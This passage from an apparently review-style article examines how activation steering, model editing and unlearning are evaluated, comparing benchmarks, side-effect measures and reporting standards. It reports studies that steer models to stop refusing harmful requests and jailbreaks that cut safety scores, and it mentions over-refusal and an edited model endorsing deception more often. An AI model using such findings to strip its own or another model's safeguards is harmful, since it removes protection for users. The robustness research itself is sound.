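Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), published a few months after the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, had already given researchers reason to suspect such damage. The company adjusted 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and politics. Scores on two knowledge benchmarks changed little at strengths between −5 and 5 but dropped sharply beyond that range. Even within the range, features affected subjects that their labels did not mention. Turning up a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" raised measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. An anti-abortion feature changed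 answers about immigration by 21.6%, while the immigration feature changed them by only 3.9%.

In a small trial, prompting had off-target effects comparable to those of steering, so the study could not determine which was more precise. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak et al., 2024) describes Anthropic's observations as similar to its own.

### What each benchmark leaves out

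Yang and colleagues built their evaluation suite, SteerScope, because they found that each existing benchmark covered only part of what steering can change. They compared its coverage with that of AxBench and three newer benchmarks: SteeringSafety (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), FaithSteer-BENCH (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) and CLaS-Bench (Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026).

| Benchmark | Intended change | Side effects measured | Main omissions |
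|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench | The answer includes a given concept | Relevance, fluency | Knowledge, reasoning, safety |
| SteeringSafety | Less refusal, hallucination or bias | Other safety-related behaviours, reasoning | Fluency, comparison with prompting |
| FaithSteer-BENCH | The model picks the target option in a multiple-choice question | Accuracy on four general benchmarks | Fluency, safety, comparison with prompting |
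| CLaS-Bench | The answer is in a given language | Relevance | Knowledge, reasoning, safety |

All four also rank methods mainly at one chosen strength, though AxBench chooses it separately for each concept.

Papers that introduce steering methods often report even fewer checks. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé reviewed twelve steering methods and benchmarks. Eight included checks for fluency or general ability, only two included checks for behaviours closely related to the target, and none included tests of whether those behaviours persisted under unusual or hostile prompts.

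Goyal and Daumé then ran all three kinds of check on steering meant to stop models refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. With one method, designed to leave justified refusals alone, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 100% of one set of harmless requests, up from 43%. MMLU accuracy fell by one point, and the model's safety score on openly harmful requests fell from 97% to 94%. The method would have looked almost free of side effects on those results alone, but when a jailbreak (text written to get round a model's safeguards) preceded the harmful request, the safety score fell from 55% to 30%.

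### Changes in safety behaviour

Siu and colleagues tested five steering methods on three models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters. They steered the models to hallucinate less, to show less bias, or to stop refusing harmful requests. The last of these makes a model less safe, and they included it to test how well safeguards withstand tampering. They then measured behaviours other than the target and summarised the changes as

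entanglement = √(average of (score after − score before)²)

Because the changes are squared, entanglement counts improvements as much as damage. A model that gained 10 points on one test and lost 10 on another would have an entanglement of 10, although its average change would be zero.

Average entanglement for reasoning was below 2% in every case, so testing these models only on reasoning would have revealed almost no side effects. Entanglement was highest for social behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring particular brands, and for moral and political judgements. For these it exceeded 10% on Llama 3.1 8B and reached about 5% on the other two models. The largest deterioration in a social behaviour was 76%, and removing refusals lowered scores on everyday moral judgement by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political answers by up to 25% to the right in one model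 and 28% to the left in another. These maximum changes are extremes from many combinations of method, model and target, so they don't indicate the usual effect.

The results also depended on how the researchers chose steering settings. By default, they discarded any setting that changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary instructions by a KL divergence of more than 0.1. Without this filter, steering had a larger effect on refusal and hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled. Steering only when a prompt resembled the kind it was meant for reduced entanglement with little or no loss of target effect, except when the target was bias.

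### Results at one fixed strength

A company deploying a steered model would probably choose a steering strength once and leave it. To imitate this, Ding and colleagues fix the strength that has the largest effect on the target behaviour in held-out questions, without considering side effects. The method must then pass three tests, or gates: control over the target behaviour, accuracy on general benchmarks, and robustness to changes in the prompt.

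For steering towards refusal, they published gate results for two methods on each of four models. None of the eight combinations passed the first gate. The four that passed the second all used contrastive activation addition (CAA), and only CAA on Gemma 7B passed the third.

That pass is misleading. The third gate uses the worst value of

retention = (probability of the target option with the changed prompt) / (probability with the original prompt)

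Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters, digits and symbols, was the worst case in all eight combinations. It brought the target option's probability to between 0.46 and 0.51, about what guessing between two options would give. The models may have been unable to read the question, but the main table of these results has no row for unsteered models to check this against. With CAA on Gemma 7B, the probability fell from 0.58 to 0.48, so CAA retained 83% and passed. On Llama 2 7B, it fell from 0.77 to 0.51, so CAA retained 66% and failed. The gate is therefore easier to pass for methods that had little effect to begin with.

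CLaS-Bench tests whether steering can make a model answer in a different language from the question. Its score is the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the right language and their relevance as rated by an LLM judge. On Llama 3.1 8B, a simple steering vector beat prompting. Difference-in-means averaged 84.5 over 32 languages, compared with 67.7 for an added instruction such as "Respond in German" and 67.3 when the instruction was written in the target language.

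Each steering method used its best layer and strength, while the prompts were fixed sentences, so a more carefully worded prompt might have narrowed the gap. Steering also did much worse than the English instruction in some languages, scoring 15.6 against 68.7 for Maltese and 8.5 against 33.5 for Tibetan. But it did better in 26 of the 32 languages, which is good evidence that AxBench's ranking of prompting over simple steering vectors does not apply to every task.

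### SteerScope's curves

SteerScope combines more of these measurements. Yang and colleagues used it to compare 19 activation steering methods with two forms of prompting and two of fine-tuning on Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The methods again had to make answers include AxBench's concepts. The main prompting baseline also followed AxBench, except that a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote the prompts. The other form of prompting inserted the concept into a fixed sentence.

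The suite has 15 metrics. One measures the target effect, and three measure how well it carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training data. The other eleven measure side effects, from lost fluency to needless refusals, and Yang and colleagues combine them into one figure:

composite = (1/11) Σ (unsteered score − steered score) / length of the scale

They reverse the subtraction for measures where a lower score is better. A composite of 0.10 means the model lost a tenth of the scale on average across the measures. Improvements count as negative losses, so a gain on one measure can cancel damage on another.

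They ran most of the steering methods at 14 strengths and plotted the composite against the target effect, so each method has a curve instead of a single point. A method would clearly beat prompting if any point on its curve had a larger target effect and a smaller composite than prompting did. No activation steering method had such a point on either model.

Some methods expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt did, but always with more damage. A-PSR, the version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method that steers at every layer, raised the concept mark by 1.20 out of 2 on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger. Its composite scores were 0.11 and 0.12. A developer who needed a very strong effect might accept that damage, so the result doesn't show that prompting is best for every purpose.

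In most cases, side effects grew with steering strength, but weak steering sometimes improved other abilities. When Yang and colleagues reversed the steering direction on the smaller model, the gains on MMLU disappeared or became losses. The direction would not matter if any small disturbance helped, so they attribute the gains to links between particular concepts and the ability being tested.

### A-PSR and prompting side by side

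A closer look at A-PSR shows how it can win on AxBench's score and still lose on the wider comparison. These are average changes from the unsteered Gemma 2 2B, for 50 concepts and English prompts, on scales from 0 to 2:

| | Prompting | A-PSR |
|---|---|---|
| Concept expression gained | 0.957 | 1.312 |
| Relevance lost | 0.111 | 0.484 |
| Fluency lost | 0.014 | 0.068 |
| AxBench-style score gained | 0.844 | 0.947 |

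A-PSR raises the concept score by 0.355 more than prompting does, but lowers the relevance score by 0.373 more. It still gets the higher AxBench-style score because the harmonic mean is zero for any answer without the concept. If steering changes an answer's concept, relevance and fluency scores from 0, 2 and 2 to 1, 1 and 2, the harmonic mean rises from 0 to 1.2, even though the answer has become less relevant.

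Relevance and fluency are also only a small part of the composite. On these figures, A-PSR's losses on the two measures add about 0.025 to it, compared with a full composite of 0.11. The comparison is rough because the 0.11 comes from a larger set of concepts, but it suggests that most of A-PSR's damage was on the nine measures that AxBench does not include.

The results for prompting also depend on the prompt's wording. On the larger model, the fixed sentence, which told the model to include the concept even if the answer made no sense, raised concept expression by 1.453 and lowered relevance by 0.514. A-PSR raised concept expression almost as much, by 1.410, but lowered relevance by only 0.198. The prompts written by DeepSeek raised concept expression by 1.084 and lowered relevance by 0.038. If the fixed sentence had been the only prompting baseline, A-PSR would have looked much better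 than prompting on these measures. Wording a prompt more forcefully seems to have much the same effect as increasing the steering strength.

### Prompts in other languages

Yang and colleagues also gave the steered models prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, keeping the strengths they had chosen using English. With most methods, the models expressed the concept about as strongly as in English, but their answers were less relevant. On the smaller model, 11 of the 13 methods with a sizeable effect in English reduced relevance more than they had in English, though for full fine-tuning the difference was only 0.001. Of the same 13, 9 reduced fluency more. On the larger model, 14 of 15 methods reduced relevance more than they had in English.

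FLAS, which had beaten prompting by a wide margin on AxBench with the smaller model, had the steepest drop in target effect. On that model, its gain in concept expression fell from 1.061 in English to 0.465 in the other languages, while prompting's rose slightly from 0.957 to 1.029. On the larger model, FLAS's gain fell only from 1.150 to 1.011.

### How far to trust the comparison

Giving all eleven side effects equal weight is arbitrary, so Yang and colleagues recomputed the composite with a million random sets of weights. When every possible set was equally likely, in 99.83% of draws for the smaller model and 99.92% for the larger, no other method beat prompting on both target effect and side effects. When they favoured sets that put most of the weight on a few measures, the figures fell to 88.6% and 92.1%. Someone who cares about only one or two abilities could therefore find a steering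 method that suits them better than prompting.

Reweighting can't reveal changes that a benchmark's own score hides. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that aggregate scores hid a difference between pretrained and fine-tuned models steered against social bias. The steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones.

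For comparisons at a single strength, including the A-PSR table, Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength using evaluation data, which they acknowledge may inflate the results. This favours methods with many strengths to choose from over prompting, which had only one setting. The main result uses the whole curve, so it does not depend on that choice. Testing many points also gave the steering methods more chances to beat prompting by luck, which makes their failure to do so more convincing.

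GPT-4o-mini was the only judge of concept expression, relevance and fluency. Yang and colleagues did not check its scores against human ratings, but relied on a small trial from AxBench in which five people each rated 30 answers. The judge's correlation with the human ratings was 0.58, and the correlation between people was 0.57. The judge therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but that agreement was only moderate, so small differences in these scores mean little. The scores for the other nine side effects do not depend on this judge.

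A more serious limitation is that SteerScope tested only two models, both from 2024 and with at most 9 billion parameters. In AxBench, prompting's lead over most steering methods grew with model size, so it might be wider still in larger models. SteerScope also takes its concepts from AxBench, and they often have nothing to do with the question. The comparison may not apply to changes such as the output language, where CLaS-Bench found a simple vector ahead.

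### The cross-effect matrix

SteerScope still measures only side effects that researchers chose in advance. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured a broader range by testing how steering one behaviour affects each of 66 others. The behaviours include thoroughness, concise answers, admitting uncertainty and detecting harmful intent. The results form a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured behaviour.

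The researchers used two Gemma 3 models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-7B. They excluded steering vectors that did not reliably change their own target behaviour, which left 47 to 52 vectors per model. For each vector, they generated four answers to each of 96 prompts at each of five steering strengths. An LLM judge rated every answer for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt, the researchers fitted a straight line relating the rating to the steering strength. They then averaged the slopes across prompts and multiplied the result by the width of the range of strengths to get the total change in the rating.

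To separate real effects from noise, they compared the average slope with its variation across prompts:

t = average slope / (standard deviation of the slopes / √96)

Suppose steering towards concise answers lowers the warmth rating by 0.17 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 across prompts. Then t is about −2.1, which would pass the usual 5% test. But the matrix for the smaller Gemma model has 3,432 side effects to test, so about 170 would pass by chance even if steering had no side effects. The researchers therefore used a stricter rule that limits the expected share of false positives among the effects it flags to 5%. The hypothetical effect on warmth would not pass this rule on that model.

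Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs passed, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median change among them was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random steering directions changed ratings by only about 0.007, so disturbing the activations was probably not enough to produce these effects. When the researchers rebuilt the matrix separately from each half of the prompts, the two versions correlated at 0.73 to 0.86.

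Some of these side effects are related. A single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers accounts for about 64% of the variation in the matrix. Some of the effects may therefore be unavoidable, since a more concise answer usually explains less. The study didn't build a matrix for prompting, so it can't show whether asking the model for concise answers would have fewer side effects.

Two behaviours can also affect each other in opposite ways. On the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Researchers commonly use the cosine similarity between two steering vectors to predict whether steering one behaviour will affect the other. This similarity is the same in both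 directions, so it cannot predict these opposite effects, and it explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects.

Ong and colleagues propose a different forecast:

predicted effect = (W v) · r

Here v is the steering vector, W is a matrix that estimates how a change in activations passes to a later layer, and r is a probe that detects the other behaviour there. Both W and r are learned from ordinary, unsteered answers. For the tenth of side effects predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was worse at predicting size. Knowing which behaviours usually change most was a better way to identify the largest effects.

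Both the matrix and the forecasts rely on an LLM judge. A second model's ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.93, but human raters who did not know which answers were steered reproduced the judge's ordering for only 4 of 15 prominent behaviours. The evidence that steering changes the text is therefore stronger than the evidence that each column measures the behaviour in its label.

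## How publication and review keep conventions in place

Researchers often keep using an evaluation after others have shown its flaws. Yang and colleagues showed in 2025 how much teacher forcing inflates editing scores, and editing papers from 2026 still rely on it. Readers mostly have to infer the reasons, since papers seldom explain the choice of test.

### What reviewers ask for

A peer reviewer can ask for a missing baseline or a measurement of side effects before a paper is published. No study seems to have measured how often reviewers of interpretability papers do this, or how much their requests change the results. Such a study could use the public reviews from ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and a dataset called *iclr 2026*, which pairs submissions with reviewers' ratings and comments.

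Review worked fairly well in one case with a full public record. In *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines*, Zhao, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) steered the activations of MusicGen, a model that turns text descriptions into music, to make it play a chosen note or chord. Their draft had no prompting baseline, and they measured success partly with the same kind of probe (a small model trained on activations) that had supplied the steering directions. After reviewers objected to both, they tested prompts with an added hint, such as "Note: C#", and used separate audio tools to check notes, chords and tempo. Steering beat the hints, and combining the two usually worked best.

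One reviewer also seems to have heard a side effect that the scores didn't reflect. The music on the demonstration page followed the controls fairly well but sounded worse, while the paper's table suggested weak control and decent quality. The authors replied that the page had too few examples, and added more. The same reviewer wanted a comparison with fine-tuning. The authors said they lacked the computing power to run one during the review period, and conceded that fine-tuning sets an upper limit on what their method can do. ICLR accepted the paper without the comparison.

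This is a single paper, and MusicGen is not a language model, but the outcome is what the conference timetables would suggest. For 2026, ICML, another leading conference, allowed two weeks for discussion between authors and reviewers, in messages of up to 5,000 characters. Adding a prompting baseline in two weeks is easier than fine-tuning a set of models. Reviewers are short of time too. In ICLR (2026), 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or about four each. Checking that a table has the usual columns takes them less time than thinking of a side effect that nobody has measured. This may be why unusual tests are rare, though there is no direct evidence.

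Reviewers have also honoured papers whose tests later researchers criticised. ICLR chose *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced MEMIT, for an oral presentation and listed it as a "top 25% paper". *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL, a language-processing conference. The main critiques came later, and a paper can deserve a prize for its idea, so these honours don't show that the reviewing was poor.

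Readers on a public forum asked for a stronger baseline for contrastive activation addition. Turner, one of the method's authors, had written that steering reduced sycophancy beyond what Meta had achieved by fine-tuning the model. A reader asked how Turner knew that fine-tuning could not do the same. A commenter on *Steering Llama 2 with Contrastive Activation Additions*, a forum post about the method, later concluded that the reader had been right, because fine-tuning basically removed the sycophancy and steering did not seem to add anything.

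Someone who reads only the published paper may never see such an exchange. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) write that criticism and failed replications are scattered across forums, social media, chat servers and private messages, and they propose continuous reviewing to collect them. They also describe two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third paper found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much to compare the results.

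### Scores that come with the software

Editing papers also take their tests from shared code. EasyEdit is a toolkit that runs many editing methods and scores the results, so researchers who use it don't have to write their own evaluation. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) used it to study which layer of a model is best to edit, and gave "standardized evaluation" as a reason for using it. They call the success score the most important metric in knowledge editing in their main text, but explain only in an appendix that it is computed with teacher forcing. They do not cite the study by Yang and colleagues, which had appeared a year earlier.

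Datta and colleagues used the score to decide which layers were best, as well as in the final table. They write that a score above 0.95 is "typically sufficient for practical deployment". Yang and colleagues had found that an average this high could fall by more than half once the models had to answer by themselves.

Scores this close to the maximum also make it hard to tell layers apart. On CounterFact with Gemma 3 12B, editing layer 8 scored 99.4% and editing layer 35 scored 100%. Datta and colleagues take results like these to mean that a model can have several near-optimal layers. The test may instead be too easy to show the difference. Their method of choosing a layer may still be better than the older ones, since they scored every method in the same way and also tried edits with long answers. But readers can't tell from the main tables how often the edited models would give the right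 answer in use.

Shared code can also spread good practices. EasyEdit's locality score compares the edited model's predictions with those of the original model. This avoids a problem in several other papers, whose locality scores use reference answers that the original model never gave.

Some of the people who built these tools know their limits. Yunzhi Yao, a co-author of EasyEdit, wrote *Reflection on Knowledge Editing* with Chen and colleagues. They note that AlphaEdit scores 91.13% on reworded questions after a sequence of edits to Llama 3 8B, but say that what edited models write in real use "remains unsatisfactory". A model edited to know a company's new chief executive may answer the direct question correctly but go back to the old name when the same fact comes up in a story. So the old scores can't have lasted only because nobody had noticed the problem.

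Critics also reuse old datasets and settings, with good reason. Yang and colleagues could attribute the fall in editing success to the scoring partly because they also applied both protocols to zsRE and CounterFact, with the same methods and models. If they had changed the questions, models and scoring together, they could not have told which change mattered. Thaker and colleagues likewise altered TOFU and WMDP instead of building new benchmarks.

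Papers that reuse old material also inherit its faults. SteerScope, for instance, took on AxBench's often ill-fitting concepts. Reusing published scores is riskier than reusing questions because the test may have changed since then, as it had when Jørgensen and Hansen compared their features with LoRA.

### Why a new method needs the old tests

If a researcher with a new editing method replaces the inherited tests with better ones, readers cannot compare the results with those of earlier methods unless the researcher also reruns the earlier methods on the new tests. Running both sets of tests solves the problem but takes more computing and makes the paper longer.

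Steering research has few shared tests. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* reports that most steering methods do well on datasets made specifically for them, but often aren't evaluated on common benchmarks or earlier papers' datasets. Papers also tend to report results for only a few models. In *Steering off Course*, Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, and many of the models showed no improvement.

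Shared tests can also lower a method's apparent success, as they did for activation addition, the method that subtracts "Hate" from "Love". In one abstract, Turner and colleagues wrote "we achieve SOTA", meaning state of the art, the best results so far. A later version, prepared for ICLR 2025, compares the method with several rivals on standard datasets. These are its results for reducing toxic language, where lower is better in every column and disfluency is measured by perplexity:

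| Method | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Disfluency | Toxicity, /pol/ | Disfluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | 0.127 | 16.0 | 0.323 | 19.3 |
| Activation addition | 0.101 | 20.4 | 0.305 | 48.0 |
| Best rival (LMA with a classifier) | 0.090 | 16.1 | 0.205 | 18.7 |

In the new abstract, the authors write that the method "does not achieve SOTA" and only "sometimes" preserves performance on other tasks. The later version also includes a comparison with prompting. Steering turned positive film reviews negative 39.5% of the time and prompting 26.5%, though steering produced much less fluent text. The authors attribute the weaker claims to the arrival of stronger methods and to their own standardised tests. They don't say whether reviewers had asked for any of these changes.

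Christopher Potts, a co-author of AxBench, argues that benchmarks also help researchers who are not already well known. In *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), a set of notes to a comic song about interpretability, Potts writes that an unorthodox idea is likely to get a hearing if it does well on a benchmark, while in a field without benchmarks the popular groups get attention whatever they do. Potts's example is Golden Gate Claude, which in this account led the whole field to adopt sparse autoencoders even though Anthropic had not compared it with simple prompting.

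Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn have argued that a field still working out its goals needs freedom from fixed metrics. Potts shares their worry that benchmarks encourage small improvements to old ideas, but replies that new benchmarks are cheap. AxBench took a few months on a "shoestring budget", he says, and a company of Anthropic's size could make a new variant every week. But researchers want benchmarks so that they can compare results, which would be much harder if the benchmark changed every week.

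### Caveats that get lost

Benchmark creators often describe the limits of their benchmarks, but later users ignore them. For example, some papers judged unlearning on WMDP alone. Maini and colleagues reported in the TOFU abstract that none of the methods they tried unlearned effectively. A later paper that reports only an improvement over those methods may therefore be comparing its method with ones that failed.

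Critics also leave out caveats when they summarise results. Wu and colleagues wrote that poor labels explained at least part of the autoencoders' low score on AxBench. Potts says the paper's central argument is that autoencoders are not even competitive for this kind of steering, and does not mention the labels.

Even when researchers correct their own paper, the correction may not reach every reader. At least one website that collects paper abstracts still shows the version in which Turner and colleagues claim the best results. This is probably partly because a score fits into a table or an abstract more easily than the conditions attached to it.

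### An audit of ten papers

Some conditions that a result depends on never appear in the paper. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) looked for one kind, which they call identification assumptions. These must hold before an experiment can support a causal claim. For example, if turning up an autoencoder feature changes what a model writes, the feature affects the output. To conclude that the feature is also one of the model's own basic units, researchers must assume that the autoencoder divides the activations the way the model does.

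They chose ten papers on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. One person classified all ten:

| What the coder looked for | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification assumptions stated (yes = in a section of their own) | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| A test that could show an assumption to be false | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| A performance score used in place of an assumption | 5 | 3 | 2 |

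The two papers in the bottom right cell both critique existing methods. Eight of the ten papers appeared at conferences or workshops, so reviewers there did not insist on such a section, though they may have asked about assumptions in other ways. Lin and Liu want NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML to add the requirement to their submission checklists, which suggests the checklists don't include it now.

Lin and Liu looked at only ten papers, which they picked deliberately rather than at random, and they say the counts can't show how common the practice is in the field. Most of the ten also try to explain a model rather than edit, steer or unlearn anything. Requiring a separate section is a demanding criterion, since six of the papers did discuss their assumptions to some extent.

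In a follow-up, two coders checked 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. Lin and Liu treat this as their most robust result, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. They were unlikely to find a section in the body of a paper that way, so the follow-up adds little to the finding about missing sections. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper partly disclosed its assumptions. Cohen's kappa for that question was 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The number of papers that used a score in place of an assumption was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu settled the disagreements.

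### What critics gain

Critics have incentives too. A paper called *The Mirage of Model Editing* or *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* would be hard to publish if editing worked about as well as people had thought. Critics also benefit from seeming to be first. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, which appeared in 2024, says in its abstract that the general abilities of edited models "remain unexplored", but Gu and colleagues tested those abilities on eight tasks that same year.

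Critics choose their tests too, and the choice can affect how large a problem they find. The swapped-option test hurt RMU much less when Hu and colleagues used a wider selection of terms than when Thaker and colleagues always used "SARS-CoV-2". Both studies show a real weakness, but the result from Thaker and colleagues alone would have made it look much worse. Critics can also overstate their findings, as Liu and colleagues did about negated prompts.

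Many critical papers also promote a method or metric of their own. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1 in the same paper that ranked it far above sparse autoencoders. Lee and colleagues ranked their own metric first in their comparison of unlearning metrics. Such results can be correct, but they need independent confirmation as much as claims for a new steering method do.

Critics can have trouble being heard, which may push them towards stronger claims. Potts recalls that most of the negative evaluations of autoencoders carried little weight until influential supporters of the approach began to criticise it, and that opinion then became too negative. Potts is a critic of autoencoders and works on rival methods, so this account needs some caution. But if it is right, a careful paper reporting a modest flaw would have had little effect.

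Papers that find a convention harmless are probably the hardest to publish, so readers can't tell from the published critiques how often the usual tests give the right answer. Some mixed results do appear, such as Suresh and Hariharan's reproduction of AlphaEdit.

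## Proposed reporting standards

Some remedies for misleading evaluations fix a single measurement, for example by comparing an edited model with its original instead of with a dataset's answers, or by checking an unlearning metric on models with a known history. Other proposals concern what every paper should report. Most of these take little effort to follow, but each would have exposed only some of the problems critics have found.

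### Steering

In 2024, Pres and colleagues proposed four properties for any test of steering:

- **Realistic context:** the model writes open-ended text, as it would in use.
- **Likelihoods:** the evaluation takes into account how confident the model is in the words it writes.
- **Comparability:** the same measure works for different behaviours.
- **Baseline:** the evaluation includes the unmodified model.

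They illustrated the first property by steering Llama 2 7B Chat to be more willing to accept changes to itself. When asked to authorise a more formal tone and given two options, the model chose "yes". Without the options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

For the second, they steered the model towards short-sighted choices and asked it to choose between a new car now and a better one in a year. It wrote that it would wait, which makes the steering look like a failure, but at the decisive word it gave "latter" (waiting) and "immediate" a probability of 39% each, so another random draw could easily have gone the other way. Before steering, "immediate" was not among the ten most probable words.

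Their own test used 50 prompts per behaviour. For each prompt, GPT-4 wrote one answer that showed the behaviour and one that opposed it, and the researchers measured how steering changed the likelihood of each answer. Steering towards short-sightedness made far-sighted answers less likely, but it also made short-sighted answers slightly less likely. A score based only on the gap between the two likelihoods would have counted this as a success.

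Requiring these properties would have exposed, with little extra work, target effects that appear only in multiple-choice tests. It would not have shown that prompting often beats steering, because the required baseline is the unmodified model. None of the four properties concerns side effects. The test also falls short of the first property, since the model is given prepared answers instead of writing its own. Model-editing researchers had used a similar shortcut and got misleading results. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's answers may differ from what Llama would write. They also recommend that authors state what counts as success in a steered model's text, which takes almost no work.

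In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) propose a check for a side effect that ordinary tests miss. They asked a 1-billion-parameter Llama model whether one statement followed from another or contradicted it. The model always answered that one followed from the other, even for "Alice is married to Bob" and "Alice is married to Alice".

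Steering raised the model's accuracy on contradictions to 100%. It had no side effects on other questions only because the researchers had switched it off for them. When they left it on, accuracy on rules the model already handled well fell from 99.6% to 40.4%. The vector had mainly made the model answer "contradiction". A trivia quiz would not reveal this, because "contradiction" is never a plausible answer to a trivia question.

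They therefore recommend testing an intervention on questions that the model already gets right and that have the same possible answers. This requires one more set of questions, and it would also help with the true-or-false test of edited models, in which the correct answer was always "true". The evidence for the collapse is narrow, though. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 45.2% to 74.2% on the same kind of rule, but its starting score was too low for the check to apply properly.

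### Unlearning

Thaker and colleagues end their critique of unlearning benchmarks with six recommendations. The most practical is that benchmarks should use several question formats, hold back some questions in formats that developers have not seen, and specify exactly which data to remove. Held-out formats would probably have exposed the ECO classifier's reliance on the line introducing each question, and might also have defeated the filter that searched for authors' full names.

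Thaker and colleagues also want each paper to define a threat model, which sets out what an adversary can do. It could cover whether the adversary asks ordinary or deliberately corrupted questions, can download the weights, or still has a copy of the model from before unlearning, and how much the online service reveals. The definition takes a paragraph and would clarify when a filter is good enough.

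Another recommendation is to reserve the word "unlearning" for removing the influence of specific training data. Thaker and colleagues would call the removal of a general topic "censorship" or "alignment". Much of the work on WMDP would then need a different name.

The paper's six recommendations do not include questions that mix forgotten and retained knowledge, although such questions supplied much of its evidence. Its conclusion mentions them as one possible fix for existing benchmarks. It also says that reliable solutions where privacy is critical will need formal guarantees, because even exhaustive testing is not enough. Formal guarantees would be the most demanding standard. Existing ones mostly cover simpler or fine-tuned models, and methods based on differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a model, can reduce performance significantly when many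 data points must be removable.

Thaker and colleagues recommended membership inference as a measure of remaining data, but metrics of this kind did poorly on robustness in the later OpenUnlearning comparison.

### Review after publication

These standards apply when authors write a paper, but researchers find many flaws later. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan et al.) proposes a public platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and criticisms at any time, even of a single figure. Researchers would also propose guidelines there, debate them with evidence and revise them as results arrive. A third component would record what each claim depends on. If an assumption proved false, the system would flag the claims that relied on it and alert the people following those claims.

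Editing researchers might have learned from such a record that the success score in their software used teacher forcing. The sample guidelines would have helped with other problems. They include testing steering on diverse benchmarks, reporting negative cases and running a method on a randomised model to check that the result disappears.

Lan and colleagues also describe an imaginary audit of a medical study. The researchers in the study claim to have found the parts of a model that recognise heart attacks, and they measure success by the probability of the label "urgent". The auditors reproduce the results, then switch to a measure that compares "urgent" with the non-urgent label. Several parts that had seemed important now have no effect or the opposite effect, so the main claim fails even though the rest of the study was sound.

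Checking other people's work mainly requires researchers' time, and it brings little prestige. Lan and colleagues suggest public portfolios of reviews and credit for partial contributions. They point to precedents such as MIAME, a set of minimum reporting conventions for gene-expression experiments. But their platform depends on active users, and they say it has none yet.

Lin and Liu found no dedicated section on causal assumptions in the papers they audited. They propose a narrower rule, under which authors who make a causal claim would say so in the abstract, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. They also supply templates for several methods. The rule would discourage authors from treating a successful intervention as proof that a feature is one of the model's own basic units,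 but it would not reveal a missing baseline or an unmeasured side effect.

### Searching for unexpected side effects

Instead of checking a fixed list of side effects, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, search the outputs for differences. Their pipeline works as follows:

1. The original and changed models answer the same prompts, which the researchers group by subject.
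2. For each group, GPT-5 reads 20 answers from each model and writes a hypothesis about how they differ.
3. A second language model reads the hypothesis and some new answers, without knowing which model wrote them. It rates how well each answer fits the description of the original model.
4. The researchers keep the hypothesis if these ratings distinguish the two models better than chance, after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

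To check the pipeline, they instructed a Gemini model to adopt each of 36 personas, such as someone interested in acquiring power. In every run, at least one hypothesis identified the persona, even though the prompts were about another subject. But a persona is a large change, and smaller side effects would be harder to find.

They then tested a Llama 3 8B model after ten ROME edits, and Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter model. The table shows how many hypotheses passed, averaged over three runs:

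| Prompts | Hypotheses tested | Passed after editing | Passed after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about personality and beliefs | 135 | 41.0 | 0 |
| Openings of Wikipedia sentences | 50 | 37.3 | 10.0 |
| Questions about common misconceptions | 15 | 12.7 | 0.7 |

The edits scored well on the usual measures, with 98.3% for success and 80.3% for locality. Yet the edited model often drifted into the politics of Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, and it described entertainers as political figures. One of the ten edits had named Tirana, the Albanian capital, as the city where Abel Seyler lived when he died. The model also endorsed dominance or justified deception more often. On a standard yes-or-no test of the same personality statements, its answers shifted by only about 1.5 percentage points on average.

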